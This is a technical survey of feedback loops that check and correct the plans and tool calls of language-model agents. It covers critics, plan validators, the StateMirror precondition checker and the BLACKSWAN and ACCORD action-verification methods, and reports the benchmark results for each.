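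In *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024) tested reprompting on 180 requests from a travel-planning benchmark, such as a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for $1,400. A critic that checks the plan's format runs first, because the other critics can't parse a malformed plan. The harness then combines the errors the other critics find into one message for the model, which gets up to ten attempts.

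With reprompting, the success rate rose from 4.4% to 20.6% for GPT-4 Turbo and from 0% to 5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The critics worked best together. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the success rate was 1.1% with only the format critic, 1.6% with only the critics for the user's stated constraints, and 2.8% with only the critics for common sense.

It was difficult to satisfy every critic at once. GPT-4 Turbo's final plans met 89% of the individual common-sense requirements, but only 41% of the plans met all of them. Requirements also interact. For example, changing the hotel changes both the transport and the total cost.

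Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, extended the test to three models and three more tasks: planning trips through several European cities, arranging meetings with friends, and finding a free slot in several calendars. The loop improved results for all twelve combinations of model and task, by 6 to 37 percentage points. However, the critics were the benchmarks' own scoring code, so the model could keep trying until its plan passed the code that graded it. Critics written for real users are unlikely to match what those users want so exactly.

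Their variations on the loop, mostly tested with GPT-4o mini on calendar scheduling, say more about why it works:

| Change to the loop | Result |
|---|---|
| Say only that the time doesn't work | Consistently worse than listing all objections |
| Give only the first objection | About as good as listing all of them |
| Show earlier failed plans as well as the latest | Better, with little further gain beyond ten plans |
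| Add the critics' objections to those earlier plans | No significant difference |
| Ask for several plans in each round | 87.4% solved after ten rounds, up from 61.6% |
| Ask the model to think step by step | 68.5% solved, up from 61.6% |

The benefit of showing earlier failures conflicts with Yang's advice to clear the context before every retry. Yang proves that clearing it always helps, but the proof assumes that failed attempts make later ones worse. Here the model ran at temperature 0, where it nearly always writes its most likely answer. Listing the failed plans may have helped mainly by making the model less likely to repeat them.

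The gain from asking for several plans shows how much additional candidates can help with the same checker. Comparing this search with the basic loop isn't fair, though, because the search branched at every round and tested far more plans.

Removing bad options from the prompt also worked well for one model. If the checker rejected a hotel because it required seven nights and the traveller was staying for five, the harness deleted the hotel from the data for later attempts. GPT-4o's success on the travel requests rose from 21.1% to 36.1%, whereas GPT-4o mini's hardly changed. Deleting rejected options can prevent a mistake that the model might repeat despite a message.

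### Reasoning models in the loop

In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini in a loop that checked their plans and reprompted them to correct errors. On the hardest Blocksworld problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps, o1-preview solved 24% in one attempt and 98% within seven. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes into place and can get permanently stuck, o1-preview's success rate rose from 13% to 44%.

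Extra attempts raised success on the travel requests from 10% to 65%, but they also raised the cost of the test from $68 to $432. A cheap model with many attempts can be a better choice than a more expensive model with one. On calendar scheduling, GPT-4o mini reached 97% success with up to 50 attempts, for $2.48, while o1-mini reached 94% with a single attempt, for $2.70.

Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved every problem in the standard Blocksworld set in about 0.12 seconds each. It needs the same PDDL rules as VAL, so a builder who has complete rules may not need a language model to plan. Correction loops make more sense where a program can test a plan but nobody has written a full set of rules for finding one.

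A loop also can't distinguish an impossible task from one that the model hasn't solved yet. When Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 Blocksworld goals impossible, o1-preview identified 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. The checker would reject those plans, but the loop would then use up every attempt. If the model is allowed to declare a task impossible, it may abandon solvable ones. On Blocksworld problems with random names, o1-preview wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible.

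### Correcting planning files and robot plans

A language model can write a problem file for a conventional planning program instead of writing the plan itself, and reprompting then corrects the file. *Vision-Language Interpreter for Robot Task Planning* (Shirai, Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues, 2023) describes ViLaIn, which writes the file from a photograph and an instruction, such as a request to make a salad. If the planner, Fast Downward, can't use the file or can't find a plan, GPT-4 gets the error message, explains what probably caused it and rewrites the file.

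These are the results for 100 files in the cooking domain, which came from ten problems with ten different prompts each:

| Rounds of correction | Correct syntax | Has a valid plan | Contains every correct object and fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 18% | 9% |
| One, without an explanation step | 97% | 85% | 59% |
| One | 99% | 94% | 68% |
| Up to two | 99% | 99% | 71% |

A single round of reprompting produced most of the improvement. Many of the original files referred to an object, such as a cucumber, without declaring it. This kind of error is easy to find and fix once the planner reports it.

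The planner can't detect that a file describes the wrong scene if the file is internally consistent, for instance if it lists a stack of blocks in reverse order. After correction, 94% of the Blocksworld files had a valid plan, but only 36% had all the correct objects and facts. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) therefore measures the two separately. Its loop accepts a file only after it passes checks by a parser, a domain checker, a planner, VAL and a language model, and a later test compares accepted files with the intended problem.

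*Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) has language models write the rules of a planning domain, and compares reports from a plan validator with simpler feedback about landmarks, which are facts that must become true at some point in every valid plan. The landmark feedback could be just as effective, and it is easier for a non-expert to supply.

In *CoPAL* (Joublin, Ceravola and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 plans how a simulated two-armed robot should mix ten cocktails. A rule-based program fixes simple errors without reprompting GPT-4, for example by inserting a step that frees a hand. If it can't fix an error, or if the simulator reports a collision, GPT-4 gets a message and writes a new plan, up to five times.

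Only 5.7% of plans were executable without repair, and 34.8% with the rule-based repairs alone. Every plan became executable with both kinds of repair and messages that gave the reason for each failure. Adding a suggested solution to the messages brought little further improvement. About 87% of executable plans also produced a correct drink, regardless of the type of repair. The rule-based repairs saved a lot of time, because each new plan required about 31 seconds of GPT-4 calls.

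### Correction rates compared

The table compares these results with the ceiling for independent resampling. "Attempts" includes the first one. For the three loops with 16 attempts, the final success rate is the estimate for all problems, including those GPT-4 solved on the first attempt.

| Task | Model | Checker | Attempts | Before | After | Resampling ceiling | Resampling tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
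| Blocksworld | GPT-4 | VAL | 16 | 34% | 88% | 100% | No |
| Logistics | GPT-4 | VAL | 16 | 14% | 74% | 91% | No |
| Mystery Blocksworld | GPT-4 | VAL | 16 | 4% | 14% | 51% | No |
| Blocksworld | GPT-4 | VAL, first error only | 15 | about 40% | 87% | 100% | Yes: 68% |
| Travel requests | GPT-4 Turbo | Critics | 10 | 4% | 21% | 36% | No |
| Travel requests | GPT-4o | Critics | 10 | 8% | 24% | 58% | No |
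| City trips | GPT-4o | Critics | 10 | 3% | 40% | 29% | No |
| Calendar scheduling | GPT-4o | Critics | 10 | 56% | 83% | 100% | No |
| Hard Blocksworld | o1-preview | Plan validator | 7 | 24% | 98% | 85% | No |
| Sokoban | o1-preview | Plan validator | 7 | 13% | 44% | 61% | No |
| Travel requests | o1-preview | Critics | 10 | 10% | 65% | 65% | No |
| Travel requests | o1-mini | Critics | 10 | 2% | 41% | 15% | No |
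| Cooking files with a valid plan | GPT-4 | Fast Downward | 3 | 18% | 99% | 45% | No |
| Executable cocktail plans | GPT-4 | Rules and simulator | 6 | 6% | 100% | 30% | No |

Five loops scored above the ceiling for resampling, so extra draws can't explain their gains. The clearest case is the cooking files, with 99% against a ceiling of 45%. o1-preview's result on hard Blocksworld is also strong evidence, though the gap is smaller. On the travel requests, o1-preview exactly reached the ceiling. Resampling could match that only if all 180 requests were equally difficult, so the critics' messages probably helped there too.

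The other two results for planning models are less certain. o1-mini solved only three travel requests in one attempt, and if its true rate of doing so were 5%, its ceiling would rise to about 40%. On city trips, GPT-4o succeeded on its first attempt less often than the smaller GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o may have been making one systematic mistake that a single message could fix.

The rule-based repairs account for much of the cocktail result. They achieved 34.8% alone, and at that rate six independent attempts could have reached 92%, so the messages to GPT-4 may have added little.

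For the loops below the ceiling, only the comparison by Stechly and colleagues separates the two effects. In that comparison, resampling alone accounts for more than half of the gain. The other studies in the table lack this control, which is a serious gap given how easy it is to run.

### Training on the validator's feedback

A validator's reports can also serve as training data, so that the model makes fewer errors in the first place. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (Verma, La and colleagues, 2025) introduces PDDL-Instruct, a method from MIT that trains a model in two phases. In the first, the model is trained on correct and incorrect plans with explanations of why each step is or isn't valid. In the second, it writes its own plans as chains of states and actions, VAL checks every transition, and the results guide further training. In the final test, VAL only scores the plans and gives the model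 no feedback.

The table shows how often Llama 3 8B, a small open model, produced a valid plan on 100 test problems per domain:

| Domain | Before training | First phase only | Both phases, valid or invalid only | Both phases, detailed reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28% | 78% | 89% | 94% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 1% | 32% | 49% | 64% |
| Logistics | 11% | 23% | 72% | 79% |

In training, detailed reports helped most in Mystery Blocksworld, but detailed correction messages gave GPT-4 no advantage there in Stechly and colleagues' experiment. This is probably because a model sees many examples in training of how "harmony" and the other disguised facts behave, whereas with a single message it has to work this out from the rules.

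Training moves the work of correction from every task to a single period beforehand. The checker is still needed because 6% of the trained model's Blocksworld plans and 36% of its Mystery Blocksworld plans were invalid. Verma and colleagues suggest using the trained model inside an LLM-Modulo loop, where it should need fewer rounds. Their training data came partly from the benchmark's problem generators, so the method may work less well in an unfamiliar environment.

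### What the loop adds to recent models

As models have become better planners, they have left fewer errors for reprompting to correct. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa et al., 2025) tested models on new problems based on a recent planning competition. GPT-3.5 solved none, while GPT-5 performed about as well as conventional planning programs. Disguising the names in the problems still lowered performance, but Gemini 3.1 Pro remained competitive with the strongest of these programs.

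A loop can add at most 1 − *p* to the success rate, so a model that already solves 97% of its problems has three points left to gain. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) found such a case. It compares models that plan directly with a pipeline in which agents write the problem in PDDL. On four sets of planning problems, the averages were:

| Model | Planning directly | With the PDDL pipeline |
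|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.7% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 76.6% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | about 97% | about 97% |

GPT-5.4 still gained a lot from the pipeline, which solved every problem in three of the four sets and more than 90% in the fourth. So even a recent model may not plan well by itself. Some of the gain comes from stating the problem in a formal language, and the total therefore overstates what correction alone would add.

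Schepanowski and Ling tested models on the 8-puzzle and let them continue from the position they had reached after a failed attempt. GPT-5-Thinking's best result rose from 30% to 68% when the harness also suggested how to proceed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini peaked at 18%, both when the harness asked again without explaining the error. For those two models, the benefit apparently came from the extra attempts and the saved progress. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-5-Thinking and GPT-5 mini did worse as the feedback became more detailed.

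*MathConstruct* (2025) measured how much a checker's feedback helps with math problems, rather than planning. Each problem asks for a mathematical object with certain properties, which a program can test. o3-mini solved 60.5% of the problems when it got feedback only on answers the program couldn't read, and 66.9% when it also got a detailed report of what was wrong with its solution.

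## A full case: checking the tool calls of coding agents

Shan and colleagues built StateMirror, a checker for coding agents that tests each tool call against the agent's workspace before the call runs. They measured how common invalid calls are, how many of them StateMirror catches, how often the agent then corrects them, and whether the agent solves more tasks.

### How common invalid calls are

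Shan and colleagues started with 80,036 public recorded runs of SWE-agent, a harness in which a language model reads and edits a repository to fix a reported bug. They kept at most one failed and one successful run per bug. A program picked out calls that had failed in suspicious ways, and two annotators compared each one with the workspace as it was just before the call. The annotators confirmed 9,595 invalid calls among 120,801, or 7.9%.

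| | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 3,560 | 838 |
| Runs with at least one invalid call | 46.6% | 32.3% |
| Tool calls per run | 30.1 | 16.1 |
| Invalid calls as a share of all calls | 8.2% | 6.2% |

Invalid calls are a weaker sign of failure than they appear to be in the second row, because failed runs had nearly twice as many calls and so more chances to include an invalid one. The share of calls that were invalid is much closer between the two groups. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) similarly reports comparable rates of tool errors in successful and failed tasks for agents that operate business software.

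About 43% of the invalid calls were based on a false assumption about files or the working directory, and 42% on one about Python packages and the names they define. A program can look up both kinds of fact. Most of the rest broke the tools' own rules, for example by passing the wrong arguments. These errors were concentrated in a small number of runs, and just 101 runs produced 1,220 wrong-argument calls.

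The 7.9% comes from old models. The recordings are from Nebius' *Scaling data collection for training software engineering agents*, and most of the later ones used fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. More recent agents still make a fair number of failed calls. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure rate of 5.3% for Meta's coding agent, and *LH-Bench* (2026) reports 7.3% to 9.4% for Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Failed calls also include timeouts and other faults that aren't the model's, so invalid calls must be rarer than these figures.

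Newer models can be worse than older ones at calling tools correctly. *Better Models* (Ronacher, 2026) describes a harness called Pi whose edit tool takes a list of text replacements. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added invented fields, such as `requireUnique`, to these replacements, while older Claude models didn't. In one user's session, Opus 4.8 added them about 20% of the time. Pi rejected these calls, although the edits Ronacher inspected were otherwise correct. Ronacher suspects that Anthropic trained the newer models in a harness that ignores extra fields. A strict mode, which apparently stops the model from writing fields the tool doesn't define, removed the errors in Ronacher's tests, so preventing this kind of error seems simpler than checking for it and retrying.

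### What an invalid call costs

Shan and colleagues traced 1,606 episodes that began with an invalid call and had an identifiable missing file, module or name. In 1,120 of them, the agent eventually ran a corrected version of the command. This took a median of 3 steps and 22,400 tokens. The mean was about 35,000 tokens because some recoveries used many more.

In the other 30%, the agent never retried the command. It went on for a median of 18 more steps and failed the task. This doesn't show that the invalid call caused the failure, because an agent that is already doing badly may be more likely both to make invalid calls and to not retry them.

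Errors left in the prompt may also make the model's later decisions worse, a harm that token counts don't measure. Heule and Katz claim this in *Continually improving our agent harness*, which describes the coding agent made by the company Cursor, but they give no measurement of the effect.

### From a command to a probe

StateMirror handles each call in four steps. For the first section's example, the script containing `from dvc import DVC`, they are:

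1. **Normalise.** Agents write actions in different forms, so StateMirror converts each one to a common record of the tool, its arguments, the working directory and any Python code. If the command is `python reproduce.py`, it reads that script from the workspace.
2. **Extract.** It parses the code into a syntax tree and finds two presupposed facts, importable(dvc) and symbol_defined(dvc, DVC).
3. **Probe.** It finds the dvc package in the repository, so the first fact holds. It then searches the package's `__init__.py` for a definition of DVC, or for a line that imports DVC from elsewhere and makes it available. There is neither, so the second fact is false.
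4. **Report.** It warns that dvc doesn't provide DVC. Without the warning, the script would have stopped with an import error.

StateMirror handles missing test files the same way. In one live run on a bug in Django, a framework for building websites, the agent tried to run the tests in `django/db/models/fields/tests.py`. The file didn't exist, so StateMirror blocked the command. The agent then looked through the test directory, switched to Django's own test program and fixed the bug.

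When a test file exists, StateMirror also checks its contents. For the command `pytest test_sqlparse.py::test_tokenize`, it found the file but no test called `test_tokenize`.

The facts StateMirror extracts depend on what the command does. Reading a file requires the file to exist, but creating one normally requires only the parent directory. The facts also depend on the tool's syntax. One agent wrote `search_file "ClassDef" 100 1200`, intending to search lines 100 to 1200. The tool treats the second argument as a file name, so StateMirror looked for a file called "100" and found none.

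StateMirror leaves out facts about paths or names that depend on a value that exists only while the program runs. In live use, it lets some confirmed contradictions through. For example, it doesn't block a test because of a missing import inside an existing test file, since the agent may be running the test to diagnose the problem.

The check took a median of 1.5 milliseconds. About 5% of checks took longer than 0.3 seconds, and the slowest took 11.7 seconds.

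### Detection on recorded calls

StateMirror's precision of 0.94 and recall of 0.72, worked out in the first section, come from 2,508 tool calls in failed runs of four coding agents. Shan and colleagues rebuilt the workspace as it stood before each call. StateMirror missed 390 of the 1,401 invalid calls.

A common way to combine precision *P* and recall *R* is the F1 score, 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), which is 0.82 here. The last row of the table shows calculated values for a checker that flags everything.

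| Method | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StateMirror | 1,011 | 64 | 0.940 | 0.722 | 0.817 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus as judge | 749 | 330 | 0.694 | 0.535 | 0.604 |
| Codex 5.6 Sol as judge | 759 | 427 | 0.640 | 0.542 | 0.587 |
| Kimi K3 as judge | 624 | 185 | 0.771 | 0.445 | 0.565 |
| Extraction without probing | 1,371 | 995 | 0.579 | 0.979 | 0.728 |
| Flagging every call | 1,401 | 1,107 | 0.559 | 1.000 | 0.717 |

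All three judges had a lower F1 than they would have had by flagging every call. F1 penalizes over-flagging only lightly when more than half the calls are invalid, but the judges' accuracy was also poor, between 57% and 62%. They received a summary of the repository and the agent's earlier edits, and couldn't look anything up. A judge with read access would probably do better, but it would also be slow, since these judges already took a median of 15 to 18 seconds per call.

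The version without probing skips the repository lookup and flags any call from which it can extract at least one fact, which was 94% of calls. Probing removed 931 of that version's 995 false alarms, but it also removed 360 correct alarms.

Those 360 calls make up most of StateMirror's 390 misses. In each call, StateMirror extracted at least one fact but never established that a required fact was false. Shan and colleagues trace 288 of the misses to gaps in extracting facts and reconstructing the files involved. For example, the checker missed facts implied by library function arguments and command-line options. Following imports two levels deeper added only 8 true alarms, along with 11 false ones.

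### What happens when invalid calls are rare

The precision of 0.94 comes from a benchmark in which 56% of calls are invalid. In ordinary use, most calls are valid, so there are many more opportunities for false alarms. If *b* is the share of calls that are invalid, *R* the recall and *f* the share of valid calls that the checker wrongly flags, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{bR}{bR + (1 - b)f}$$

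On the benchmark, *f* was 64 / 1,107, or 5.8%. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls and 8% are invalid, as in the SWE-agent recordings. The checker would flag about 58 of the 80 invalid calls and 53 of the 920 valid ones. Its precision would be 52%, so nearly half its warnings would interrupt a valid call.

In live use, the precision was much higher. Shan and colleagues ran SWE-agent on 385 tasks while StateMirror logged its warnings without blocking any calls. It checked 3,829 calls and flagged 50, of which 46 failed immediately. The benchmark's false-alarm rate would have produced about 200 false alarms, but there were at most four.

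The likely reason is how Shan and colleagues chose the benchmark's valid calls. They searched the recordings for signs of failure, such as error traces, found 2,687 candidates, and discarded 179, leaving the 2,508 calls in the benchmark. Even the valid calls therefore come from apparent failures. They are probably mostly scripts and tests that ran into some other problem, and such code contains many imports and paths that a checker can misread. The search excluded easy cases, such as successfully listing a directory.

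The rebuilt workspaces may also have caused false alarms, because they lacked some files that existed only briefly during a run. A live checker uses the real workspace instead.

A smaller test on successful SWE-agent runs shows that precision alone can be misleading. The test included 823 invalid calls and only 43 valid ones. StateMirror had a precision of 0.989 and a recall of 0.532, which implies 438 true alarms and 5 false ones. It therefore wrongly flagged about 12% of the valid calls, twice the rate on the main benchmark, even though its precision was higher here.

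In the live test, nobody searched the calls without warnings for missed errors, so the live recall is unknown. StateMirror also checked only about ten calls per task, probably fewer than the agent made. A builder can get a more relevant estimate by logging warnings on their own agent for a while, without blocking any calls, and counting how many flagged calls fail.

### How often the agent repairs a flagged call

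Shan and colleagues tested repair in three ways:

| Test | Flagged calls | First replacement cleared the fault | Replacement also ran successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled revision | 100 | 95 | Not tested |
| Short live test | 46 | 45 | 45 |
| Longer live trial | 79 | 73 | 66 |

In the controlled test, the agent received its earlier context, the invalid call and StateMirror's warning. Seven of the 95 repairs introduced a new fault, leaving 88 replacements with no fault the checker could detect. In four of the five failures, the agent replaced a missing name with another name the package doesn't provide. A list of valid names might have prevented this.

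For the longer trial, Shan and colleagues replayed 79 runs up to a call that StateMirror had flagged, then let the agent continue with blocking switched on. One agent ran out of steps before it produced a replacement call. Some of the others repeated the mistake in a different command, for example by again relying on a package that wasn't installed.

StateMirror itself determined whether a replacement had cleared the fault. The number of replacements that ran successfully is a more independent measure, but it is too strict, since a script that reproduces a bug may be meant to end with an error.

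None of these tests compares the warning with resampling or with the ordinary error message. Agents often recover from ordinary errors. In *LH-Bench*, they corrected about 70% of their errors themselves, including more than 85% when a compiler or similar program reported the fault, but only 17% when the problem was an ambiguous configuration signal. StateMirror's main advantage may therefore be that it warns the agent sooner, since many of the calls it flags would have produced a clear error a moment later.

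The longer trial also measured what blocking saved:

| Average per run | Warnings logged only | Invalid calls blocked | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 739.2 s | 622.7 s | −15.8% |
| Steps | 56.0 | 52.7 | −6.0% |
| Tokens | 805,000 | 709,900 | −11.8% |
| Tasks solved | 48 of 79 | 48 of 79 | None |

The saving of 3.4 steps is believable because it is close to the median number of steps needed to recover from an error in the recordings. But Shan and colleagues give no margin of error, and they didn't continue the same runs a second time without blocking to see how much the averages vary by chance.

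The percentages also apply only to the 79 of 475 runs that had a flagged call. If the other runs used about as many tokens each, the saving across all runs would be about 2%. By comparison, Nanda and colleagues reduced token use by 5.3% across all sessions in a 15-day trial at Meta. Their system uses a language model to review the agent's work every few steps and add advice. It is less precise than a probe, but it also responds to loops and to agents that depart from their instructions.

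### Why the agent solved no more tasks

Coding agents usually recover from an invalid call. The command fails, the error message shows which file or package is missing, and the agent tries something else. Nearly a third of the successful SWE-agent runs contained at least one invalid call. Preventing an invalid call saves a few steps, but the agent would often have solved the task anyway.

The errors that cause a task to fail tend to be harder to notice. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,794 runs of seven models on command-line tasks. Of the successful runs, 71% had recovered from at least one error. In the failed runs, the error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7, but the first visible sign of it came around step 16.

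False assumptions caused 31% of these decisive errors, more than any other cause. Many of them never make a command fail, so they fall outside what StateMirror looks for. In one run, GPT-5 used a command to find the repository and change into its directory. The command printed nothing and left the agent where it was. The agent assumed it had worked, built a whole website in the wrong place and got its first error at step 23. A checker couldn't have worked out the path in advance without running the search itself.

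A better error message doesn't help if the agent draws the wrong conclusion from it. In another of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the shell reported that the program `sudo` didn't exist. The agent concluded that it lacked permission and put the files in the wrong directory. StateMirror could have detected that `sudo` was missing, but the agent already had that information from the shell.

Success rates can also stay flat outside coding. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) describes an agent whose harness blocked every attempt to change a record before a required verification. Violations fell from 4.3% of record-changing calls to none, while the share of tasks completed stayed about the same (46% without the block and 49% with it). The block was still worthwhile because its purpose was to prevent unauthorised changes.

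Some checks help coding agents solve more tasks. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports that success fell from 18% to 15% without a check that rejected edits with syntax errors. In *EviACT* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), rejecting code changes that didn't apply or compile raised a bug-repair system's success rate by 7.2 percentage points.

These checks examine the agent's edits. A bad edit stays in the repository and can spoil all the agent's later work, whereas a failed import usually changes nothing. This probably explains much of the difference, though the experiments used different models and tasks.

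EviACT checks where the agent looks for the fault, whether its change compiles and whether the relevant tests pass. The system solved 81.0% of tasks when it enforced all three checks, but only 72.7% when it just told the model the results. A precondition check wouldn't catch most of the failures that remained across four benchmarks: 45% involved the wrong part of the code and 39% a wrong change in the right place.

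The StateMirror trial was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. The two totals of 48 may include different tasks. If eight tasks went from failure to success and eight went from success to failure, a true gain or loss of about ten percentage points would still fit the data.

### Limits and where to start

StateMirror works only on Python projects so far. Another programming language would need its own code for extracting facts and probing them. The live tests used one harness, SWE-agent, and one model, Qwen3.8-27B, and results can change a lot with a different pairing. In *Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026), Qwen3-Coder-Next attempted the same 100 tasks in six harnesses and solved 63 with OpenHands but 22 with SWE-agent.

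A more basic limit is that the checker cannot detect errors that depend on facts that exist only at run time. These errors account for most of the low recall on successful runs, where many errors involved missing object attributes or temporary files. When Shan and colleagues excluded them, recall on failures during execution was 79%. To catch them, a checker would have to run part of the program, which takes time and may change the workspace.

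The benefit may also shrink as models improve. StateMirror flagged about 1.3% of the calls it checked in the live test, compared with 7.9% in the older recordings. Heule and Katz write that Cursor has removed many of the guardrails it built for its agent in 2024, including one that showed code errors to the model after every edit.

For an agent that still makes many invalid calls, file paths are a good first thing to check. False assumptions about files and directories accounted for 43% of the invalid calls in the SWE-agent recordings, and paths work much the same way in every programming language.

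## Valid actions that are still wrong

A user asks an agent to split last night's $120 dinner bill among the people who were there. The agent finds three guests on the invitation and sends each of them a payment request for $30, leaving $30 for the user. All three accounts exist and every request goes through. But one guest had cancelled by message before the dinner, so the agent has billed someone who wasn't there, and it should have asked the other two guests for $40 each.

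*Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) uses this example, without the amounts, to argue that a wrong action can pass every check of whether it is right. The payment requests are valid under Shan and colleagues' definition, because a payment request presupposes that the recipient has an account, and each recipient does. The builder can't just add "the recipient was at the dinner" to φ, because most payment requests have nothing to do with dinners. That requirement comes from this user's request, and the agent never opened the message that shows whether it was met.

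Every plan from the SayCan baseline could be executed, but raters judged only 28.9% of them correct. Blocking invalid calls also did not change the number of solved coding tasks, and one likely reason is that valid calls can still be wrong.

### Looking for evidence against an action

Oh and colleagues built BLACKSWAN, a checking procedure in which the agent's own model tries to show that an action is wrong before it runs. The agent acts by writing short pieces of Python code that call functions in various apps. Each piece goes through five steps:

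1. If the code would change the environment, the harness withholds it. Code that only reads runs immediately.
2. The model writes down what this piece of code, by itself, should achieve for the user's task.
3. The model lists up to five specific ways in which that expectation could turn out to be false. It can't look anything up at this stage.
4. The model investigates with up to 50 read-only probes and marks each suspicion as confirmed, dismissed or deferred.
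5. If the model has confirmed any suspicion, it writes a replacement using the evidence, and the replacement goes through the same steps. Otherwise the code runs.

The prompt for the third step lists five kinds of fault: the wrong object, an incomplete set, the wrong value or function, existing state that changes the outcome, and words in the task that the code ignores. For the dinner bill, the model might suspect that someone on the invitation didn't come, and a search of the messages would confirm it.

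When the code would end the task, the third step is instead to ask which parts of the task may not be done yet. Without this question, the procedure would be bad at catching omissions, because it examines only the actions the agent proposes.

BLACKSWAN doesn't always stop an action that the model believes is wrong. After three rewrites at one step, the harness runs the last version even if the model has confirmed a suspicion about it. This is tolerable in a benchmark, but not when the agent is making a real payment.

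In one test, a user had alarms for all their work meetings and asked the agent to disable the ones for meetings that coworkers had cancelled by email. The agent searched for "cancel meeting" and found two emails. It then searched for other wording a coworker might have used, such as "postpone" and "cannot make", and found a third email with the subject "Skip this time?"

### Results and cost

This test comes from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out everyday tasks using 457 functions in nine simulated apps. The table shows the share of tasks solved with the model Qwen3.5-27B, averaged over three runs. "Thinking" means the model reasons before it answers.

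| | Normal tasks, thinking | Challenge tasks, thinking | Challenge tasks, no thinking | Cost per challenge task, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no check | 72.4% | 58.4% | 48.0% | $0.047 |
| ACCORD | 79.4% | 63.5% | 55.0% | $0.130 |
| BLACKSWAN | 88.3% | 84.7% | 81.5% | $0.447 |

On the challenge tasks with thinking enabled, BLACKSWAN solved 26 more tasks per hundred than ReAct but cost 9.4 times as much. Each additional task solved cost about $1.50, close to the $1.60 for ACCORD. These costs are based on full price for all input text and would be lower on a service that discounts repeated text.

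More computation alone doesn't explain the result. BLACKSWAN without thinking wrote fewer tokens per challenge task than ACCORD with thinking (7,300 against 10,500) and still solved 18 more tasks per hundred, though it read much more text.

The gain was smaller for a stronger agent. With GLM-5.3-Flash, ReAct solved 77.5% of the challenge tasks, and BLACKSWAN raised this to 83.5% at 8.9 times the cost. With the small model Qwen3-4B, the share solved rose from 12.2% to 27.6%.

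On WebShop, a simulated online shop, BLACKSWAN raised the success rate from 38.1% to 50.8%. The checking prompts for WebShop also included information about how the shop works, such as that every task ends with buying exactly one product, and this information may account for some of the gain. On ALFWorld, ReAct alone solved 98.8% of tasks, which left almost no room for improvement.

### Looking for evidence in favour of an action

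*ACCORD* takes the opposite approach, according to Oh and colleagues. Before each write, a second model call, the grounding agent, looks for evidence that the action is ready to run. It copies every constraint in the user's request word for word, checks whether earlier observations settle it, and makes read-only queries where they don't. It then approves or rejects the action. If it can't determine whether the action is correct, it is prompted to approve.

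The design responds to two kinds of failure. In a sample of 30 failed AppWorld runs with GPT-5 mini, the main cause in 11 was that the agent hadn't looked up a fact it needed. In 10 others, the agent had seen the fact but overlooked it. Overlooked facts were more common in ALFWorld, where they accounted for 20 of 30 failures.

In the original experiments, ACCORD raised GPT-5 mini's success rate on the challenge tasks from 42.0% to 62.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 73.4% to 84.2%. But most of GPT-5 mini's gain came from instructions added to the main agent's prompt to explore the apps first and to inspect content rather than guess. These instructions alone raised its success rate to 60.4%. The grounding agent added only 2.2 points, though it added 6.0 on the normal tasks. The instructions are worth trying first, since they need no second model call.

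Asking the model to reconsider its writes without consulting the environment didn't help. GPT-5 mini's success rate on the challenge tasks fell slightly, to 40.1%.

On the alarm task, ACCORD's grounding agent also looked for cancellations that the main agent had missed. But it searched for "cancel", found the same two meetings and approved ending the task. In another task, the user asked whether they had recently returned a crescent wrench. The grounding agent found the return of a "Craftsman 8-Inch Adjustable Wrench", noted that the name didn't include "crescent", and approved the answer "no". The shop's records listed the product's type as "crescent wrench". BLACKSWAN solved both tasks, though Oh and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate its advantage.

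### How much the direction of the search matters

BLACKSWAN and ACCORD differ in many ways besides whether the checker looks for evidence for an action or against it, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of that difference, although Oh and colleagues say it does. BLACKSWAN also has the special question at the end of a task, makes the agent read a function's documentation before calling it, and has the model match the words of the task to the available functions. It keeps the blocked code in the prompt, whereas ACCORD removes it.

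Oh and colleagues also had to rebuild ACCORD from its description. They gave every system one worked example, which put ACCORD at a disadvantage. With three examples and thinking, their version solved 71.9% of the challenge tasks instead of 63.5%. In tests without thinking, the number of examples hardly affected BLACKSWAN's results. Correcting for this still leaves ACCORD about 13 points behind BLACKSWAN. ACCORD's tighter limits on probes and rejections don't explain the gap either, since in one run they took effect only 12 times in 2,916 checks.

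The ablation is a much better test of direction. Oh and colleagues varied the question that BLACKSWAN asks and whether the model writes down its answers before it starts probing. These are the success rates on the challenge tasks without thinking:

| Question | Answers written down first | Answers formed while probing |
|---|---|---|
| How could this action be wrong? | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| What must be true for this action to be right? | 76.0% | 72.6% |

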